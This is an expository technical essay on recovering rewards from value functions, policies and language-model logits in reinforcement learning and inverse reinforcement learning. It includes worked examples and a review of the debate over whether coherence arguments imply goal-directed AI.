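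The three Q-functions below all have the state values (10, 2, 0), but their reverse-engineered rewards differ.

| Action | Q̂₁ | Reward for Q̂₁ | Q̂₂ | Reward for Q̂₂ | Q̂₃ | Reward for Q̂₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 8 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| A, go | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| B, back | −4 | −9 | 2 | −3 | 0 | −5 |
| B, go | 2 | 2 | −3 | −3 | 2 | 2 |

Q̂₁ gives the shaped reward and Q̂₂ gives the state-only reward. Q̂₃ has the right greedy policy, "go, go", but its reward is not a shaped version of the true one. To see why, write the Bellman equation for Q̂ under its own reward r̂ and the equation for Q* under the true reward r, and subtract. With  for the advantages of Q̂, A* for the true advantages and Φ = V* − V̂,

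r̂(s, a) − r(s, a) = [Â(s, a) − A*(s, a)] + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

If the advantages agree everywhere, the bracket is zero and only a shaping term remains. Shaping never changes advantages, so no choice of potential can remove a difference between them. Under Q̂₃, staying in A is 1 worse than leaving, instead of 2, and going back from B is 2 worse than going on, instead of 6.

This affects how the reward ranks poorer policies. Under the true reward, an agent in A gets nothing whether it stays there forever or moves back and forth between A and B. The reward for Q̂₁ keeps this tie, and both policies are worth 6. Under the reward for Q̂₃, staying is worth 8 and moving back and forth is worth about 8.7, so comparing imperfect agents with that reward would give a different ranking.

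If the reward also depends on the next state, Q̂ determines only its average over the possible next states. Skalse and colleagues prove that once the Q-function and the dynamics are known, the reward can vary only in ways that keep this average fixed. The reward therefore matches a shaped reward in expectation, but the two can differ for particular next states.

Optimality requires V̂(s) to equal the largest Q̂(s, a) over actions a, and this condition does not involve the reward. A system that outputs state values and Q-values separately can fail it whatever the reward is. Passing it shows only that the two sets of values are consistent with each other.

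### Any policy together with any values

So far an optimal agent has always taken a best action. Many models of behaviour instead reward an agent for keeping its choices varied. Entropy regularisation adds λ times the entropy of the policy to the reward at each step, where the entropy −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s) is 0 for a certain choice and largest when all actions are equally likely. The number λ sets the strength of this bonus. The optimal policy and values then satisfy

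π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ ) and V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp( Q(s, a) / λ ).

The second formula is the "soft" maximum in the soft Bellman equation. Every action has a positive probability, and better actions have higher ones.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that any strictly positive policy π̄ and any function v of the state are jointly optimal under exactly one reward:

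f(s, a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)] + λ log π̄(a | s).

Their proof bounds the gap between v and the true soft values at the states where it is largest and smallest. The contraction property of the soft Bellman equation gives a shorter argument:

1. Under the reward f, the Q-value implied by v is f(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] = v(s) + λ log π̄(a | s).
2. The soft maximum of these Q-values is v(s) + λ log Σ_a π̄(a | s). The probabilities add up to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the result is v(s).
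3. The function v therefore satisfies the soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution. Putting v and Q into the formula for the optimal policy returns π̄.
4. No other reward will do. Taking logarithms in the formula for the policy gives λ log π̄(a | s) = f(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] − v(s), and this equation fixes f.

The first two terms of f are the upper limit on the reward from the inequality for optimal values. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so each action's reward is at most its limit, with a larger gap for rarer actions. The entropy bonus makes up the difference. An action with probability 0 would need a reward of minus infinity, so the policy must be strictly positive.

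Suppose that λ = 1, the values are again (10, 2, 0), and the agent should choose each of its two actions with probability 0.5 in both A and B. Since log 0.5 is about −0.69, the required rewards are 4.31 for staying in A, 8.31 for leaving, −3.69 for going back from B and 1.31 for going on. If the agent should instead leave A with probability 0.9, the values stay the same, but the reward for leaving rises to 8.89 and the reward for staying falls to 2.70.

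Cao and colleagues explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to choose. The policy accounts for n(k − 1) of them, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, the same as the number of state values. Even perfect knowledge of the policy therefore gives no direct information about the value function.

The simplest case sets v to 0 everywhere, which makes the reward for an action λ times the logarithm of its probability. Every state then has the same value, so the agent has no reason to plan ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods for learning rewards from demonstrations tacitly assume the demonstrator is short-sighted in this way.

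### When the construction fails

The subtraction needs the transition probabilities, and its result is only right for those probabilities. Suppose half the attempts to leave A now fail, but each attempt still gives the shaped reward of 9. Trying to leave then has a value of 9 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) = 12, so the candidate's value of 10 is no longer correct. Someone who knew about the change could compute a new reward that makes 10 correct again.

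The values must also be bounded if there are infinitely many states. In the endless corridor with γ = 0.5, giving each cell n the value 2^n is consistent with a reward of zero everywhere, but the true value of every cell is 0 because the agent never receives any reward. The uniqueness proof does not apply here because it requires the largest gap between two value functions to be finite. A discount of 1 creates a similar problem unless every episode must end.

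The construction also requires that any step can have a reward. If only moves into G can be rewarded, the actions in A are worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1 according to the candidate's scores. Neither equals 10, and no reward for moving into G can change that.

A value function that gives a nonzero value to a state where the episode ends is wrong under every reward. Suppose a candidate gives G a value of 6. If the process continues in G forever, a reward of 3 per step makes this correct, because 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6. But if the episode ends on arrival in G, no reward can follow, so the true value of G is 0. This is why Skalse and colleagues, like other users of the shaping theorem, require a potential of 0 in terminal states. The reverse-engineered reward for the other states must likewise use 0 as the value of G, whatever value the candidate gives it.

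### Learning Q-values instead of rewards

The same inversion is now used in practice. In imitation learning, a program learns to act from records of an expert's behaviour. Some methods look for a reward that explains the behaviour, traditionally with an outer search over rewards and an inner search that trains a policy for each one. Training the reward and the policy together is often unstable.

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, replace both searches with one over Q-functions. A soft Q-function determines a policy through the formula above, with λ = 1. It also determines a reward through the soft version of the inverse Bellman operator,

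r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V_Q(s′)], where V_Q(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a).

This operator, too, is provably one to one for any fixed policy, so searching over Q-functions loses nothing compared with searching over rewards. The method looks for the Q that maximises the average of φ(r_Q(s, a)) over the expert's actions, minus (1 − γ) times the average value V_Q of the starting states. The function φ discourages large rewards, for example by penalising their squares. The objective is concave in Q, so in principle every local maximum is a global maximum.

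On Atari games, IQ-Learn outperformed earlier imitation methods by a factor of 3 to 7 while using a third as many environment steps. Garg and colleagues also found that the rewards it recovered correlated highly with the true ones, and they took this as support for using the method to infer rewards.

Kang's analysis of the objective weakens that second conclusion. Without the penalty, the values telescope along the expert's path and the objective reduces to the average of Q(s, a) − V_Q(s). This is the log-probability that the learned policy assigns to the expert's actions, so the method only fits behaviour. Adding any function c(s) to all the Q-values in a state changes the implied reward by a shaping term but doesn't change the fit, so only the penalty selects one reward from the family.

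There is no general reason for the penalty to select the true reward. In the three-state example, an expert who always follows the best plan receives true rewards of 0 and then 8. Shaping with Φ = V* gives a reward that explains the plan just as well but is 0 for both moves, −2 for staying in A and −6 for going back from B. A penalty on squared rewards along the expert's path is lower for this shaped reward than for the true one. The correlations that Garg and colleagues measured are therefore evidence about how well the penalty and the network suited those tasks. Every reward in the family is Bellman-consistent with its own Q-function, so consistency could not have identified the true one.

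Hejna and Sadigh extended the approach to human comparisons, in which a person watches two short clips of behaviour and says which is better. The usual method trains a reward model on these judgements and then trains a policy on the reward model. Their method trains a Q-function directly and computes the implied reward when needed. It performed about as well as more complex methods on robot-control benchmarks, with fewer parameters.

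Hejna and Sadigh encountered the same freedom in choosing a reward. Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change which of two equally long clips is better, but it raises every Q-value by c/(1 − γ). Without a penalty, the Q-values could keep rising during training and never settle. Hejna and Sadigh also note that a reward that changes sharply after a tiny change in the state is a valid output of the inverse operator, even if it is unrealistic.

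### A language model as a Q-function

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities with the same exponential formula that gives the entropy-regularised policy. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses this resemblance to treat writing as an MDP in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token, and each transition adds that token to the text. There is no discount, and the value is 0 once the text ends.

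If the logits are soft Q-values, the Bellman equation gives each token a reward equal to its logit minus the soft value of the next state. "From r to Q*" concludes that a language model is therefore always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. The full formula also subtracts a term for a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model that training is meant to keep the new one close to.

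The contraction argument does not apply without a discount, so the proof that rewards and Q-functions correspond one to one relies on the structure of text. Adding tokens never leads back to an earlier state, so the possible texts form a tree. Suppose two different rewards had the same Q-function. If we work backwards from the ends of the texts, we must reach a first token for which the rewards differ. All later rewards agree, so the next state has the same value under both. The Q-values for that token must then differ, which contradicts the assumption. Conversely, the subtraction gives a reward for any set of logits.

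This reward adds little to the probabilities, as a tiny model shows. The model first writes "yes" or "no", with logits of 2 and 0, and then a full stop or an exclamation mark, which ends the text. Both marks have a logit of 1 after "yes" and 0 after "no". With a temperature of 1 and no reference model, the soft value after "yes" is log(e + e), or about 1.69. The reward for "yes" is then 2 − 1.69 = 0.31, and the reward for either mark after it is 1, for a total of 1.31.

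Adding 10 to both logits after "yes" leaves the two marks equally likely, so the probability of every text is unchanged. But the soft value after "yes" is now 11.69, so the reward for "yes" falls to −9.69 and the reward for the mark rises to 11. The total is still 1.31. For every complete text, the total reward equals the log-probability of the text plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Under this implied reward, the best response is the most probable one.

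Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the logits contain this free shift, show that it is a potential in the sense of the shaping theorem, and warn that the resulting reward may not be smooth or well behaved. They focus on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adds outside information by training a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. The constant for the prompt cancels when the total rewards of the two responses are compared, so the human judgements do restrict the implied reward of whole responses. How that reward is divided among the tokens is still a matter of convention. Rafailov and colleagues use β log(π/π_ref) as the reward of a token, where π and π_ref are its probabilities under the trained and the reference model and β is a temperature.

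They tested this reading on a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts. When they edited a correct summary to include a false salary and a false job title, the token rewards were low for the false details and changed little elsewhere. This is encouraging, but rests on a few examples inspected by eye. They also searched for responses with a higher implied reward by keeping several promising continuations at each step instead of one. With five continuations, the summaries won 10 to 15% more often against human-preferred ones. With more, the summaries became very long and won less often. The logits were an exact Q-function for their implied reward throughout, so the decline must come from a gap between that reward and what makes a good summary.

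Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) join the two lines of research in *Beyond Imitation*. They prove that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model to reproduce example answers, is a special case of IQ-Learn with no discount and no extra penalty on the reward. This agrees with Kang's observation that IQ-Learn without its penalty only fits behaviour. The paper also shows that a token's log-probability equals a reward plus the change in soft value from one state to the next, and uses these log-probabilities for further training. Log-probabilities are never positive, so maximising their sum would favour short answers. To avoid this, Li, Vu and colleagues subtract the log-probabilities of a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning. The difference rewards tokens that became more likely in the second half of fine-tuning.

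Training on this signal improved four models in head-to-head comparisons with their fine-tuned versions, so the recovered reward can be useful. Li and colleagues also guarantee that gains in the recovered reward carry over to the true reward, but the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest gap between the two rewards, which their method does not measure. Another theorem bounds errors in the recovered reward by errors in the policy. It assumes a strongly convex penalty, but the equivalence with fine-tuning holds for the version without one.

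Other researchers have drawn stronger conclusions from the logits. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes work that extracts an "endogenous reward" from any model trained to predict the next token. The survey adds that the derivation assumes the training text is near-optimal expert behaviour. *LC-ERD* (2026) goes further and argues that ordinary training builds a reward that captures the logical consistency of the data. The algebra alone can't support this claim, because it works equally well for a network with random weights. Evidence for any link to logic has to come from the training text and from tests of the extracted reward.

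*ShiQ* (2025) uses the same interpretation of logits but starts with a reward for each token and trains the logits to satisfy the Bellman equation for that reward. The Bellman error is informative here because it is nonzero when the logits do not fit the chosen reward, and training can reduce it.

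## How does this relate to the claim that every behaviour maximises some utility?

The result about value functions resembles a better-known claim that an agent maximises some utility function whatever it does. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number. An agent maximises expected utility if it always takes the action whose outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether the claim is trivial, partly because it can mean different things for policies, histories and value functions.

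### Three objectives made to order

Every deterministic policy is optimal for some reward. One such reward is 1 whenever the agent takes the policy's own action and 0 otherwise. In the three-state example with γ = 0.5, one policy stays in A and goes back to A from B, so the agent never reaches G. Under the reward built from this policy, the agent receives 1 at every step, for a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. No policy can do better, because no step gives more than 1.

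This policy construction assumes that the process never ends. Suppose instead that γ = 0.9, that entering G ends the episode, and that the policy stays in A but goes from B to G. In B, following the policy earns 1 and ends the episode. Going back to A earns 0 now and then 1 at every later step, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent does better by deviating from the policy. A reward of 0 for the policy's own actions and −1 for all others fixes this, because the policy then earns a total of 0 and no other policy can earn more.

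Every course of events also maximises a utility function over whole histories that assigns 1 to the history that happened and 0 to every other. Unlike the policy construction, this history construction works even for an agent that acts differently on two visits to the same state. But it doesn't distinguish between actions in situations that never arose, because every action there leads to a utility of 0.

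Finally, every value function is Bellman-consistent for some reward, as the subtraction in the previous section proved.

| Starting point | Objective built from it | What the objective makes correct |
|---|---|---|
| A deterministic policy | 1 for the policy's own actions, 0 for others | The choice in every state |
| A history | 1 for that history, 0 for all others | The choices the agent made |
| A value function | Each score minus the discounted value of the next state | The scores |

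In each case, someone records what the agent did, or what its scores were, and then picks an objective that fits the record. Some objective fits any possible record, so finding one is no evidence about the agent.

### Choices and scores

The policy and history constructions rationalise a system's choices, whereas the reverse-engineered reward rationalises numbers inside the system, which may not determine its behaviour. For example, a chess program can display an evaluation of the position while taking its moves from an opening book.

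Suppose a system in the three-state world has the scores Q̂₂ from the previous section, which are highest for staying in A and for going back from B, but a separate fixed rule makes it go from A to B and on to G. Under the reward that makes these scores exact (5 for either action in A, −3 for either action in B), the system's behaviour is suboptimal, because starting from A it collects 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 when it could have collected 10. The reward that gives 1 for the system's own actions makes the behaviour optimal but the scores wrong, because the correct Q-values are then 2 for each "go" and 1 for each alternative.

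If a system takes an action that it scores below another available action, then either its scores are wrong or its policy is suboptimal, whatever the reward is, because an exact Q-function gives its highest scores to the best actions. Comparing scores with choices can therefore reveal an error even when nobody has fixed a reward, but it requires a score for every action, not just for every state.

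Isaiah Andrews, an economist at MIT, describes a similar gap in language models in *Revealed Rationality* (2026). Yamin and colleagues asked models for probability estimates in decision tasks and tested whether these fully explained the models' choices. They found violations, so the models do not seem to base their decisions on the stated probabilities alone. The experiment concerns beliefs rather than values, but it is a reason not to assume that a system acts on the numbers it reports.

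### Shah's argument about coherence

The dispute about utility grew out of coherence arguments, which are arguments that an agent with inconsistent preferences will waste things it wants. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) illustrates this with a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner pays a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom at no charge, ending up with the original slice and a penny less. The argument concludes that an agent that avoids all such losses must act as if it had consistent utilities. Yudkowsky adds that this does not settle what the agent should value.

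Some people went further and argued that very capable AI systems would not make such visible mistakes, so they would look like expected-utility maximisers. They concluded that these systems would pursue goals, perhaps dangerous ones.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputed the last step in a 2018 essay, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He used a version of the history construction that assigns a utility of 1 whenever the agent takes the action its own rule prescribes given the history so far, and 0 otherwise. A robot that only twitches maximises this utility, as does a program that always picks the option labelled "A", but neither is goal-directed in the ordinary sense. Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces the argument to two premises, that every behaviour maximises some utility function and that not every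 behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not imply having goals.

Fernandez calls Shah's argument sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Shah thought people would probably build goal-directed systems. He argued only that the mathematics of coherence can't establish this without a further premise about what a system cares about or how people will train it. *A simple toy coherence theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) treats the slogan that anything can be modelled as a utility maximiser as usually a sign of ignorance, but makes an exception for Shah, who knew the slogan was misleading in isolation and used it to make a different point.

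### Grace's reply

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made two objections to Shah's argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). One is that the argument is about which behaviours are logically possible, but forecasting requires knowing how probable they are. Even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it may still make some behaviours much less likely.

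Her other objection is that an agent can behave in a way that looks coherent while being internally incoherent. She imagines an assistant program that offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 version with morning classes, and then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. An observer can always suppose that it wanted exactly this sequence. But if it actually wants the user to have money and a good membership, it has paid an extra dollar for nothing, and its own preferences give it a reason to change. Grace compares two parked cars, one with a couple who are happy to sit there and one with a couple who disagree about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

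Designers and competition can push an agent in the same direction as its own reasons do. Grace expects the agent to end up with preferences similar to those it started with, but with less conflict between them. A creature that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen will more likely settle on twelve than start wanting to ride dolphins. As it wastes less effort, it will also tend to look more goal-directed.

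She doesn't claim that this force is strong, and notes that people still choose incoherently in well-known experiments. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four conditions for an agent to reform itself: the agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, face losses large enough to matter, want to fix the problem and be able to alter its own preferences. An agent with circular preferences might not want to fix the problem, because it saw each trade that led to the loss as an improvement and might conclude that losing money is good.

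The objection about probability is correct, but it depends on which utility functions are likely at the start. If every assignment of utilities to histories were equally likely, every history would be equally likely to have the highest utility, and learning that an agent maximises utility would not make any behaviour more likely than another. Grace can argue for a push towards goal-directed behaviour because she expects AI systems with preferences to start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks. That assumption is plausible, but it is the kind of extra premise Shah asked for.

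In the objection about internal conflict, preferences have the same role as a fixed reward in the Bellman equation. Once we know them, choices can be inconsistent with them. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that nobody has a satisfactory account of what these preferences are. Grace's tentative criterion is a tendency to favour certain outcomes across many circumstances. That is also a pattern of behaviour, so Shah's construction applies to it. Ngo's objection is strong when we have only behaviour to go on, but weaker when someone can examine the mechanism, as a passer-by could by looking through the window of the second car.

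Shah and Grace largely came to agree that coherence may push an agent with weak or conflicting goals towards stronger ones, but that it doesn't show that an intelligent system must have goals.

### Utility over specified things

Another reply, from Wentworth and Lorell, is that coherence arguments are about whether a system maximises utility over some specific things, not over anything at all. They accept that any policy is optimal if the reward at each step is unrestricted, because the reward for its next action can be large enough to outweigh everything later. Their theorem allows only utilities over the final state, and some policies are not coherent under that restriction.

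Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) shows that whether behaviour is coherent can depend on this choice. A traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 more to return to San Francisco. If utility covers whole histories, the traveller may like round trips. If utility depends only on which city the traveller is in, and staying put is always possible, the behaviour is incoherent. One of the cities must be at least as good as the others, and leaving it costs $50 and can't lead anywhere better. But the rewards in a Markov decision process can also depend on actions, and a reward worth more than $50 for each leg of the trip makes the traveller's behaviour rational.

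Restricting utility to states excludes some reasonable goals. Ngo gives the example of wanting at least one person to read your book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment may not contain enough information to tell whether this has happened. The restriction may also be weaker than it looks, since the traveller returns to San Francisco older and with new memories. If these details make it a different state, the traveller has never gone in a circle. Ngo later lost confidence in his two definitions of coherence, though not in the broad argument.

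A reader of *A simple toy coherence theorem* made the same point with a building that has two entrances and two prize rooms. Choosing room A from the front door and room B from the side door looks inconsistent if only the room matters. But if each state also includes the route, "room A from the front" and "room A from the side" are different outcomes, and the choices are no longer inconsistent.

Coherence can therefore be a real test, but only after someone decides which differences between outcomes count, since the theorems don't specify these. Wentworth replies in the same discussion that made-to-order utilities are usually short-sighted, rewarding details close to the system, just as the policy construction rewards each action as soon as the agent takes it. A system that steers distant events through long plans must maximise utility in a less trivial sense. This argument applies to long-range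 planners, but we still need separate evidence that a given system is one.

### What a representation theorem establishes

Economists have long dealt with this problem by fixing the kind of objective in advance. A representation theorem states that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective of a given kind rationalises it. Andrews proposes using such theorems to test language models. One of them, Afriat's theorem, concerns purchases at different prices.

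Suppose a shopper has $4 and always prefers more fruit to less. On Monday apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and the shopper buys two oranges. Two apples would have left $2 for more fruit, so the shopper must prefer two oranges to two apples. On Tuesday the prices are reversed and the shopper buys two apples, which implies the opposite preference. No utility function over fruit fits both days if more fruit is always better. Without that condition, a utility function that gives every basket the same number would fit any purchases. A utility function that also depended on the day would fit too.

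Andrews similarly chooses to count it as a violation when a model answers differently after the same problem is rephrased, although an unrestricted utility function could treat each phrasing as a separate outcome.

If a model's answers pass such a test, no further check of the same answers can show that the model is irrational by that standard, because the axioms are both necessary and sufficient. Yet many utility functions may fit the answers, and Andrews stresses that the beliefs and utilities behind perfectly coherent choices could be terrible. He cites Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who found that larger language models mostly satisfy the axioms of expected utility but sometimes have unappealing goals. Later tests by Ajayi and colleagues (2026) found substantial incoherence, so the trend towards coherence is disputed. Whether or not that trend holds, a model could choose coherently and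 still pursue a bad objective.

### What vacuity does not imply

A system can have an objective of its own even though every behaviour maximises some utility function. Consider a program that stores a reward of 8 for entering G and plans its moves by value iteration. It also maximises a reward function that gives 1 for each action it chooses and 0 for any other, but the stored reward produces its behaviour. If someone changes the stored 8 to −8, the program stops entering G, which is evidence about its objective that a list of its past moves could not provide.

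Objectives that rationalise the same behaviour are also not all equally good at predicting what happens next. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects every option above $600,000, with nothing available in between. These choices fit a price of $510,000 per life or one of $590,000, but an administrator using the first price would reject an option at $550,000, while one using the second would accept it.

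The same can happen with rewards. An agent in the three-state world always goes from A to B and on to G, which fits both the original reward of 8 for entering G and a reward of 1 for each of the agent's usual actions. Suppose a door now leads straight from A to G. If entering G by any route earns 8, the door is worth 8 and the old route 4, so the agent should use the door. If only its usual actions are rewarded, the old route is worth 2 and the door 1, so it should ignore the door. After the trial, someone could still write a new reward to fit whatever the agent did, but a prediction based on one of the two earlier rewards would have been wrong.

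## How much of a reward can be recovered from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. At least two rewards fit the agent that always walks from A to B to G, and they lead to different predictions about what it would do if a new door connected A to G.

If the aim is only to copy the agent in the same surroundings, any reward that reproduces its behaviour will do. Predicting what the agent will do in new surroundings requires knowing more about its reward. Cao and colleagues connect this to a criticism that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. He argued that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a pattern fitted to past decisions can fail when used to forecast the effects of a new policy. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano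 and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tax on financial transactions. To assess its impact, an economist needs to know what investors want from trading as well as how they have traded.

### The reward that explains everything

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem in 2000 and noted that if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, because every policy earns zero. No behaviour can therefore rule out the zero reward, whether the agent heads for G, stays in A forever or wanders at random.

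One remedy is to require the observed action to be strictly better than the others, but this still leaves too many candidate rewards. Cao and colleagues point out that any positive reward for the observed action and zero for the rest would meet this requirement. Ng and Russell considered rewards that depend only on the state, and chose the one that separates the expert's policy from the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but there is no general reason to expect the expert's real reward to have the widest margin.

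Skalse and colleagues exclude the zero reward by assuming that an expert takes every optimal action with some positive probability. Any action the expert never takes must then be inferior, whereas under the zero reward all actions are equally good. This is a strong assumption, since a commuter with two equally good routes may always take the same one out of habit. The learned reward may then wrongly treat the unused route as worse, but it will not make a bad route look optimal.

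A perfect expert's behaviour shows only which action is best. If an expert sometimes chooses inferior actions, the frequency of each choice also shows how much better one action is than another. Most methods therefore assume that experts follow the exponential rule from the discussion of entropy regularisation, which makes better actions more likely but gives every action a nonzero probability.

### The same model in economics

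Economists studied this problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice, in which someone repeatedly picks from a short list of options and each choice affects later ones. A well-known example is John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines. In these models, the payoff of an action is the reward r(s, a), which the researcher wants to estimate, plus a random shock that only the decision-maker sees. The decision-maker picks the action with the largest sum of Q-value and shock.

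This looks unlike an agent with no hidden payoffs that earns a bonus for varying its actions. Kang proves that the two models are mathematically the same if the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. With a discount factor γ and a temperature of 1, the argument runs as follows:

1. A Gumbel variable with location ν is below x with probability exp(−e^(−(x−ν))). The largest of several independent Gumbel variables is below x only if all of them are, so its probability is the product, exp(−e^(−x) Σ e^(ν_i)). This is again a Gumbel distribution, with location log Σ e^(ν_i).
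2. Let the Q-values set the locations, and shift the shocks so that their mean is zero. The expected value of the best option is then log Σ_a exp Q(s, a), the soft maximum.
3. Integrating over the shocks shows that action a comes out on top with probability exp Q(s, a) / Σ_a′ exp Q(s, a′), which is the exponential rule.
4. The Q-values therefore satisfy the soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution.

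Given the same reward, both models therefore produce the same Q-values, policy and distribution of observed data. An observer who sees only states and actions cannot tell whether an agent has hidden payoffs or a taste for variety, however much data they collect.

The limits on what researchers can recover are also the same. Kang traces the analysis to Rust (1994) and to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002). Magnac and Thesmar showed that two rewards lead to the same choice probabilities exactly when they differ by a potential-shaping term, and Cao and colleagues later gave the corresponding result for entropy-regularised agents. This is because a reward that produces policy π with soft values v must have the form v(s) − γE[v(s′)] + λ log π(a | s). Two rewards with the same policy share the last term, so they can differ only by a shaping term.

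### What different observations leave open

Skalse and colleagues extend this result to many other kinds of data. They put two rewards in the same group if both would produce the same observations, even with unlimited data. One kind of data is less ambiguous than another if it splits the rewards into finer groups. Anything computed from an object is at least as ambiguous as the object, so a policy computed from Q-values can't reveal more about the reward than the Q-values do.

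The table shows which changes to a reward an observer could detect if they knew the dynamics and, for the exponential rule, the temperature.

| Change to the reward | Visible in Q-values | Visible in an exponential-rule policy | Visible in the set of optimal actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving reward between possible next states, with the same average | No | No | No |
| Potential shaping | Yes | No | No |
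| Making an inferior action worse | Yes | Yes | No |

If attempts to leave A succeed half the time, a reward of 6 for success and −2 for failure gives the same Q-values as a reward of 2 for every attempt. Skalse and colleagues call this change a redistribution over next states. It also allows any reward for a transition that never occurs. If no action in the old building leads from A to G, even perfect knowledge of the agent's Q-values there doesn't determine the reward for going through the new door from A to G.

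Potential shaping changes the Q-values but not the advantages. In the three-state example, with γ = 0.5, staying in A is worth 2 less than leaving, with or without shaping. So an agent that applies the exponential rule to its optimal Q-values, with a temperature of 1, leaves A 88% of the time in both cases. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity remains if the agent uses soft Q-values instead.

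Optimal actions alone narrow down the reward the least. Cutting the reward for G from 8 to 1 doesn't change the best plan, but an agent following the exponential rule would then leave A only 56% of the time. The best plan also stays the same if the reward for staying in A falls by 100, or after any other change that keeps the optimal actions' rewards at the limit described earlier and the rest below it.

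Recordings of an optimal agent may reveal even less about the reward than its full policy does. An agent that starts in B goes straight to G and never visits A, so the recordings are consistent with any reward below 8 per step for staying in A. At 8 per step, A would be worth 16 and going back to it from B would be worth 8, so the agent would have a second optimal plan.

People's judgements can determine a reward more precisely than behaviour can. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who compares two clips and is more likely to err when the clips' total rewards are close. If the person can compare any two clips, including an empty one, the answers determine the reward of every possible transition. For example, if the person prefers a single step to nothing 73% of the time, the step's reward is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Perfectly accurate comparisons reveal less, because they show the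 order of the clips but not how far apart their rewards are. Real studies seldom offer an empty clip, and comparisons between clips of equal length do not reveal the constant that Hejna and Sadigh encountered.

### Picking one reward from the family

Researchers need something besides the behaviour to identify a single reward. For example, suppose an agent in the three-state world chooses between its two actions with equal probability in both A and B. It follows the exponential rule with soft Q-values, with γ = 0.5 and a temperature of 1.

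The classical method in economics is to fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, usually at 0. Magnac and Thesmar proved that this determines all the other rewards, and Kang sets out the steps. The ratio of two choice probabilities gives the difference between the two Q-values. For the anchor action, the Bellman equation then reduces to

V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − log π(anchor | s),

where the expectation is over the states that the anchor action leads to. This equation contains only one unknown function and has one solution. The Q-values and rewards follow by subtraction.

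If "stay" and "back" are the anchors and G gives no reward, then V(A) = 0.5 × V(A) + 0.69, so V(A) = 1.39, and V(B) is the same. Every reward is then 0 except for a reward of 0.69 for entering G, which makes up for the entropy bonus the agent loses by entering a state where it has no more choices to make.

The table compares this answer with two others. The second row gives the answer with the "go" actions as anchors, and the third gives the answer when the reward is assumed to depend only on the current state. In the last column, "go" in A now leads directly to G, while the reward for each state and action stays the same.

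| Assumption | A, stay | A, go | B, back | B, go | Each step in G | Predicted "go" in A after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay" and "back" pay 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 38% |
| Both "go" actions pay 0 | −0.17 | 0 | −0.52 | 0 | 0 | 44% |
| Reward depends only on the state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 50% |

All three rewards reproduce the observed choices exactly, but their predictions differ. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which policies the model can fit. That is correct for the original environment, but the choice of anchor can affect predictions for a new one.

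An anchor can be evidence if researchers know its payoff independently. In Rust's bus study, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the researcher supplies its payoff, the cost of a new engine, instead of estimating it from the choices. Setting an action's reward to 0 merely because the equations need a reference value is a convention. It selects one reward from the family that fits the behaviour, with no particular reason to think that reward is the agent's own.

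Sparsity, the assumption that few rewards differ from zero, isn't enough to identify the reward in this example. The first and third rows each have a single nonzero entry, but one predicts 38% and the other 50%. A designer who knows that the task gives a reward only once, on arrival, can rule out the third row.

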